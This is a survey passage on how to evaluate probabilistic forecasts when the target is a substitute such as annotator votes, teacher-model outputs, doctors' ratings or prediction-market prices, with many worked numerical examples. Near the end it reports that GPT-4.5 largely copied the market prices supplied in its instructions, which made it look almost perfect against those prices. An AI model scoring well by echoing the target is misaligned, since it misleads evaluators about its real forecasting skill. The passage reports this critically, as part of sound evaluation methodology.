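After 256 symbols, the observed frequency is almost the same as the Bayesian prediction, so such small errors don't show that the models follow Bayes' rule. Short sequences are a better test. After four symbols, the smaller model's averaged forecasts were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency. But they were only 0.02 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the Bayesian prediction for a different prior.

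Chlon and colleagues made the forecasts more consistent across different orderings of the examples by changing how the model recorded each example's position. The variance between orderings fell by a factor of 21, but the forecasts got worse, with log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636.

The extra loss due to the order of the worked examples is one result that evaluators can check on real data, because measuring it requires only outcomes. On a general knowledge exam, averaging the smaller model's forecasts over 16 orders reduced log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and barely affected accuracy. On factual questions with supporting passages, the reduction was 0.104 per token for the Qwen model but only 0.010 for a Llama model.

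### Imitating a Bayesian or an oracle

A model can also learn by imitating someone who reasons correctly from limited evidence. Linlu Qiu and colleagues called this Bayesian teaching and compared it with ordinary training on correct answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result and examined the internal workings of the trained models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*.

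In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, then learns which flight the user preferred. The assistant isn't told the user's tastes, which stay the same throughout. A Bayesian program assigns a probability to every possible set of tastes, updates these probabilities after each round and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

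Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of the language model Gemma 2 on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. They trained another copy on the flights the user preferred, which only an oracle could know in advance. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared both models with the Bayesian program.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian program | Trained on the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the same flight as the program | 84% | 69% |
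| KL divergence from the program, when they agree | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| KL divergence from the program, when they disagree | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Scores based on the user's choices would have been harder to interpret, because even the Bayesian program matched only 81% of those choices in the last round. When three of the user's earlier choices were random, the program matched 42%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Comparing recommendations with the program's can distinguish a bad recommendation from a reasonable one that the user didn't want.

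The divergences compare the models with probabilities from a formula that gives more probability to flights with higher expected value. These aren't posterior probabilities that the user prefers each flight, and the researchers set the formula's sharpness to fit the two trained models as closely as possible. At the original setting, the program gave its top-ranked flight 46% on average, while the models gave theirs 74% and 72%. The first model's lower divergence shows that it was closer to this adjusted standard, but doesn't show that its confidence was right. Its training labels were recommendations without probabilities, so they didn't indicate the program's confidence.

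To see what the models had learned about the user, Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated the user's tastes from each model's internal activity and put these estimates into the Bayesian program's formula. Agreement rose only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on the program, but from 69% to 78% for the model trained on the oracle. The oracle-trained model had therefore learned things about the user that its recommendations didn't fully reflect.

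The Bayesian program's advantage as a teacher probably comes from removing noise in a limited training set, as in the distillation experiments. Two other language models showed a similar pattern, but all these results come from one highly structured task. For most real decisions, nobody has a program to calculate the ideal recommendation.

### Averaging over uncertain risks

Unlike the flight program, which averages over uncertain tastes, most medical risk models use coefficients estimated from past patients as if they were exact. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) compares the resulting "plug-in" risks with the posterior mean, which averages a patient's predicted risk over all the plausible coefficients.

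For example, suppose two equally plausible sets of coefficients give a patient risks of 2% and 8%. The posterior mean is 5%, but a plug-in estimate based on the average coefficients would be about 4%, because logistic regression adds effects on the log-odds scale. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 4.5%, only the posterior mean supports treatment. It is the right guide because the expected benefit of treatment rises linearly with the probability.

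Sadatsafavi and Riley first compared the methods on the GUSTO-I heart attack data. They fitted models to small samples and scored them on deaths among the remaining patients. They used net benefit, which counts treating patients who would die as a gain and treating those who would survive as a loss. With 500 patients and a treatment threshold of 2%, the standardised net benefit averaged 0.0253 for plug-in risks and 0.0303 for posterior means. One version of the posterior mean did as well with 250 patients as a plug-in model would have with about 327.

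They then simulated patients whose true risks they knew, and scored the forecasts against those risks. Scoring them against simulated outcomes would have given the same results on average but required more patients. The posterior mean again did better at low and moderate treatment thresholds, but slightly worse at high ones. For instance, with very little data and no prior shrinkage, using the posterior mean reduced net benefit at the highest threshold from 0.095 to 0.082.

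This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees the advantage of the posterior mean only if the prior and the model are right. In the simulations, the true coefficients came from a different distribution than the priors, and two-thirds of the designs had the wrong number of predictors. Real models are rarely exactly right either. The gain on real heart attack patients is encouraging, but a hospital with a high treatment threshold would have reason to check the result on its own patients.

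Because Sadatsafavi and Riley knew the true risks, they could also check whether each simulated patient's 95% interval contained the right risk, which can't be checked from outcomes alone. Between 91.7% and 95.5% of the intervals did, depending on the prior and the amount of data. When a model lacked some relevant predictors, however, they defined the right risk as the best approximation the model could give, so 95% of the intervals could contain it even if many missed the patients' true risks.

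### Running a language model more than once

A language model can attempt the same task many times, so evaluators can estimate its success rate as precisely as they like without constructing an artificial world. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate posterior distribution for the success rate on each task. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, one success in one attempt gives a 95% interval from 16% to 99%. After 70 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is about 60% to 78%.

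One run per task can be enough to estimate a model's average success rate over a large benchmark, but it can't show how many tasks the model performs reliably, just as single labels couldn't separate ambiguous X-rays from clear ones. On single runs, a model with a 70% chance of completing each of 20 household tasks scores about the same as one that always completes 14 and always fails the other six. Repeated runs would quickly reveal the difference, which would matter to someone choosing a household robot.

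Kher and colleagues used four real benchmarks, including 15 household tasks in a text simulation and 27 questions that require web searches. They found tasks that the same model completed on some runs and failed on others. They also found harmful requests that a model seldom refused, though it refused nearly all the others.

Repeated runs can be expensive, so Kher and colleagues choose the next task to run by how much another result should reduce uncertainty about how many tasks are reliable. Running a task again is of little use if it has succeeded every time in a long series. On the household and web-search tasks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than dividing the runs evenly among the tasks. It helped little with the harmful requests, because nearly all of them led to the same behaviour.

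These success rates come from real systems, so there is no need to ask whether an artificial result carries over. But they depend on the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. If another model marks the answers and its marks also vary, the rate describes the two models together. A new version of either model may change the rate, so the evaluator would have to measure it again.

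## Opinions and model outputs used as target probabilities

Evaluators can't rerun an illness or an election the way they can rerun a language model on the same task. When they want a target probability for such an event, they often use a substitute, such as a share of annotators' votes, a larger model's output, a doctor's rating or a market price. In some cases the substitute doesn't correspond to any event, and when it does, it may be far from that event's probability.

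### Vote shares and majority labels

Annotators who label data for machine learning, for example by deciding whether an online comment is abusive, often disagree. Many datasets record only the majority's answer, which is a thresholded label, so a comment that 70 of 100 annotators find abusive gets the same label as one that all 100 find abusive. If 70 of 100 annotators find each comment in a set abusive, a model that predicts 70% for every comment has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 against the majority labels, and a model that predicts 100% has an ECE of zero.

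Baan, Aziz and colleagues objected to ECE on these grounds in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), four years before Leznik. They tested the language model RoBERTa and an imaginary "oracle" on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The oracle gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. With three possible answers, ECE compares the probability of a model's top answer with how often that answer is correct.

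| Forecaster | Agreement with the majority | ECE against the majority | Average distance from the vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle's top answer is always the majority's, so it is always counted as correct. Its whole ECE is the gap between this 100% accuracy and its average confidence of about 75%. The effect would be smaller on most datasets, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs chosen because at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them.

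Temperature scaling is a standard correction that makes all of a model's forecasts more or less extreme by adjusting a single number. It cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four-fifths but barely brought the model's forecasts closer to the vote shares. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two distributions match. For comparison, Baan and colleagues built forecasters from random samples of 20 votes per pair. RoBERTa's errors were often much larger than those forecasters' errors, with or without temperature scaling.

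Baan and colleagues call this distance a proper score, but it is proper only if the vote shares are accurate. With one vote per item, the distance becomes the absolute error, which rewards overconfidence. Even with several votes, the shares are noisy. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a comment abusive, the share among five of them differs from 70% by an average of 17 percentage points. With 100 annotators, the average difference is about 4 points.

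Single votes are still useful when paired with a better score. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* fitted temperature scaling, which uses log loss, to three kinds of label. It then measured ECE against votes drawn at random from the annotators' answers.

| Labels used for the correction | ECE, image classifier | ECE, RoBERTa on ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 4.3% | 10.6% |
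| Full vote shares | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| One random vote per item | 1.5% | 2.8% |

A random vote is noisy but right on average, so thousands of them worked as well as the full vote shares. Dataset creators could therefore fix much of the problem by publishing one randomly chosen vote for each item. A more flexible correction fitted to the majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling on both tasks. The paper also reports gains on photographs of skin diseases, but the dermatologists' votes were simulated, so these gains are weaker evidence about real disagreement between doctors.

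Majority labels can still be useful for this purpose. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) took a model trained on majority labels to rate the severity of cyberbullying, and measured the gap between how well its forecasts fit the vote shares and the best fit that sampling noise allows. Temperature scaling closed half of this gap without using any vote shares. A small correction fitted to the shares closed most of the rest, and retraining the model on them added only a little more.

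A method that predicts the majority label well may be worse at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways of getting a distribution from a language model across 120 settings. Asking the model to state the distribution was better for predicting how people would disagree, while asking for an answer many times and counting the results was better for predicting the majority label.

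### Opinions about questions that have an answer

For a matter of judgement, such as whether a comment is abusive, the vote share is the quantity of interest. No later event will settle the question, so researchers can check the share only by asking more people. The share still depends on whom they ask and how. Dai and colleagues give this dependence and the limited number of votes as reasons to build artificial worlds instead.

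A vote share means something else if the question has a right answer. Suppose a photograph shows either a wolf or a dog, and the two are equally common. Ten annotators look at it, and each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. If seven say it is a wolf and three say it is a dog, Bayes' rule gives odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3}\approx 30$$

to 1, or a probability of about 97%. The vote share of 70% is a good estimate of how many people will say "wolf" but a poor estimate of the probability that the animal is one.

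In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) compared vote shares with reference answers in 39 datasets and found that the shares were generally underconfident, as in this example. They prove that in a very large crowd, vote shares can be calibrated only if the annotators are almost always right. The main alternative, which Dawid published with A. M. Skene in 1979, estimates each annotator's reliability and combines the votes by Bayes' rule. It tended to be overconfident, probably because it assumes that annotators err independently, when they often make the same mistakes.

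Singer and colleagues also took an existing set of people's answers about whether one text implied another, and collected language models' answers to the same questions. Vote shares had an ECE of 16.9% for the people and 1.5% for the models, while the Dawid–Skene method had an ECE of 6.8% for the people and 8.9% for the models. It is hard to know which method to trust for a new crowd without some reference answers to check it against.

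Votes can also exaggerate the probability of an event. If ten radiologists each think a growth has a 70% chance of being malignant but must answer yes or no, all ten may say yes. The vote share is then 100%, although nobody on the panel is that confident. An evaluator can avoid this by asking the radiologists for probabilities, but still needs biopsy results to check whether the panel is right.

### Copying a teacher

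Fang and colleagues describe a teacher model's probabilities as only estimates. A student model's fidelity is how closely its probabilities match the teacher's, and it can be perfect even when the teacher is badly calibrated.

Suppose the teacher gives each case in a group a probability of 90%, but the event happens in only 70% of them. The table compares three students that each use a single forecast for the whole group.

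| Student's forecast | SMECE against the teacher | Large-sample ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, like the teacher | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 70%, the event rate | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 |

SMECE and ECE rank the students in opposite orders. The student that copies the teacher has a SMECE of zero, but its Brier score is no better than that of a constant 50% forecast.

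Outcomes can reveal this kind of error quickly, but labelling more cases with the same teacher would never reveal it. If the event happens in 14 of the first 20 cases, for example, a count that low has only about a 1% chance under the teacher's forecasts.

Leznik calls the comparison with outcomes "a different and less relevant question" for a student model. That is reasonable if a company wants a cheaper model that behaves like the old one, since the student that gives 70% would be a poor replacement. But if people will use the student's forecasts to make decisions, the event rate matters more than the teacher's probability.

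Even a student's fidelity to its teacher depends on which of the teacher's probabilities the evaluator uses. Engineers often soften these probabilities, moving them closer to even, before training the student. With two classes, Fang and colleagues' formula raises the odds to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature setting. At τ = 2, the teacher's odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so its 90% becomes 75%. A student that has learned this target perfectly is 15 percentage points below the 90% that a user of the teacher would see.

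### Whether a doctor's 70% is a posterior

Leznik's argument about the radiologist applies to an expert's rating only if the rating equals the posterior probability. The radiologist must therefore know how common cancer is among such patients, weigh the scan correctly and report the result honestly. A doctor whose prior is much too high, like many of the surveyed physicians, can say 70% when the evidence supports only 4%.

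Leznik writes that for probabilistic labels, "There is no binary truth underneath them waiting to be revealed." This is true of a vote on whether a comment is abusive, but the radiologist's patient has a growth that is either malignant or benign.

Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, treats a stated probability as a measurement of a posterior probability and argues that such measurements need calibrating. Dixon writes mainly about language models. In one example, a model reads a patient's notes, for which the correct posterior probability of needing urgent care is 60%. The model gives a 38% probability to the phrase "urgent review" and 17% to "immediate escalation", a total of 55%. A differently worded prompt makes "immediate escalation" the more likely phrase but gives the same total. Although the totals agree, both are 5 percentage points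 too low. If the model writes that the probability is 70%, that figure needn't match either the 55% total or the correct 60%.

Dixon extends the theory to experts and diagnostic tests. The simplest check on the radiologist's probabilities uses past biopsies. If the radiologist gave 100 patients a 70% probability of cancer and 55 of them had it, a hospital could treat the next 70% as roughly 55%. This correction is limited because it gives the same number to every patient rated 70%, even if their risks differ. Patients with low ratings may also never have a biopsy, so the record may contain little evidence about those ratings.

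An evaluator who wants a separate target for each patient needs some other source of posteriors. Dixon had exact posteriors for 520 financial scenarios because the posteriors came from a probability model specified in advance. A hospital would have to fit a model to its records, and Ferrer and Ramos warn that a reference posterior is "yet another model of the posterior, one that we trust to be good".

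Ferrer and Ramos point out that different assumptions lead to different references. One statistician might fit a smooth curve to the records and get 70% for a patient, while another might divide the same patients into age groups and get 62%. A forecast of 70% has no error by the first reference and an error of 8 percentage points by the second. The statisticians can't settle which reference is right by appealing to the true distribution, which Ferrer and Ramos consider ill-defined outside simulations. The statisticians could compare their models by the Brier score on new patients, but then outcomes would decide which reference to trust.

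The same objection applies to ECE, though less strongly. If every forecast is different, each occurs only once, and its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. To get a useful frequency, the evaluator must group similar forecasts, which proper scores don't require. This grouping amounts to a simple model of how the event rate varies with the forecast.

### Prices for events that haven't happened yet

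Prediction markets such as Polymarket sell contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%. This is convenient for testing AI forecasters because an evaluator can compare a forecast about 2030 with today's price instead of waiting to see what happens.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained small language models by rewarding forecasts close to the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, assuming that these prices approximate the true probabilities. Levy used prices because outcomes are noisy. For example, a model that correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on 6 never gets the maximum reward when the reward depends on a single roll.

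To see how much this noise matters, Levy trained a model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, replacing it with 100 with that probability and with 0 otherwise. The results were closer to those of a model trained on the correct answers in one run, but closer to those of a model rewarded only for using the right format in another.

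After training on market prices, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Levy also used prices for the test, so the result shows that the small model matched the market more closely, but not that it would have forecast the events better.

Scoring forecasts against a market price gives an answer much sooner than scoring them against outcomes, but it can rank the worse forecaster first when the price is wrong. Suppose the price is 60% and the right probability is 70%. Measured by squared distance from the price, a forecaster who says 60% has no error, and one who says 70% has an error of 0.01. The forecaster who says 70% scores better on average against outcomes, but an evaluator needs about 520 outcomes to detect this reliably.

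A market price needn't even equal the traders' average belief. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites Charles Manski's 2006 caveat about markets whose traders disagree. Suppose 60% of traders think an event has a 65% chance, the rest think it has a 20% chance, and everyone stakes the same amount. If "yes" contracts trade at 60 cents, the first group buys them and the second buys "no" contracts at 40 cents. Both groups buy the same number of contracts, so the "yes" price stays at 60 cents, although the average belief is 47%.

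### How well prices do against outcomes

ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, scores forecasts against actual outcomes. Forecasters get 500 questions every two weeks, half of them from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the benchmark uses the market's own Brier score to measure how hard each market question was. It then subtracts this score from the forecaster's. The market price therefore serves as a competing forecast, and a forecaster who knows better than the market can still get credit.

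*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, shows how hard the market price is to beat. On 3,175 resolved questions, the market price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.077, and the price from ten days earlier, which the forecasters were given, scored 0.084. Many of the questions were easy, since half the prices were within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

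Across 57 of these questions, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) predicted more accurately than the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 compared with 0.100. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.035. With so few questions, this is only moderate evidence against treating the market price as the right probability.

A forecaster can also score well by copying the target probabilities. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the exact price given. An evaluator who used those prices as the target would have rated its forecasts almost perfect.

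By July 2026, leading AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But a good score on market questions may depend heavily on the market price. On the index Dominus uses, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The score for that strategy depends on the questions, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives about 81.5 on its own selection of questions.

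A fair comparison also needs a price from the right date. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on Manifold, a prediction market. The closing price reflects news up to the moment the question resolves, which the models couldn't have seen, so the study also used the last price before each model's training data ended. If nobody had placed a bet by then, it used the market's starting probability, which reflects at most one person's opinion because it is 50% unless the market's creator chose another number.

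Other benchmarks avoid the need for a substitute by using questions that resolve quickly or have already resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes waiting for questions to resolve as the gold standard. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) shortens the wait by using 30 Polymarket questions a day that resolve the next day, though success on these may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting next year's events. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a benchmark of 1,907 questions that have already resolved. The AI systems do their research in a frozen copy of the internet, so they can't look up the answers. Evaluators still have to make sure the systems didn't learn the answers in training.

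The table matches each substitute with the purposes for which evaluators use it.

| Substitute | What the evaluator wants to know | What to compare the forecasts with |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' votes | How people will judge an item | Vote shares, or one random vote per item |
| Annotators' votes | Which answer is correct | Reference answers |
| Teacher's output | Whether the student can replace the teacher | The teacher's probabilities |
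| Teacher's output | Whether the student's probabilities are right | Outcomes |
| Doctor's rating | Whether a model reproduces the doctor's opinion | The doctor's ratings |
| Doctor's rating | Whether a model estimates patients' risks well | Biopsy results |
| Market price | Whether a model agrees with traders | The price when the model made its forecast |
| Market price | Whether a model forecasts well | Outcomes, with the price as a rival forecast |
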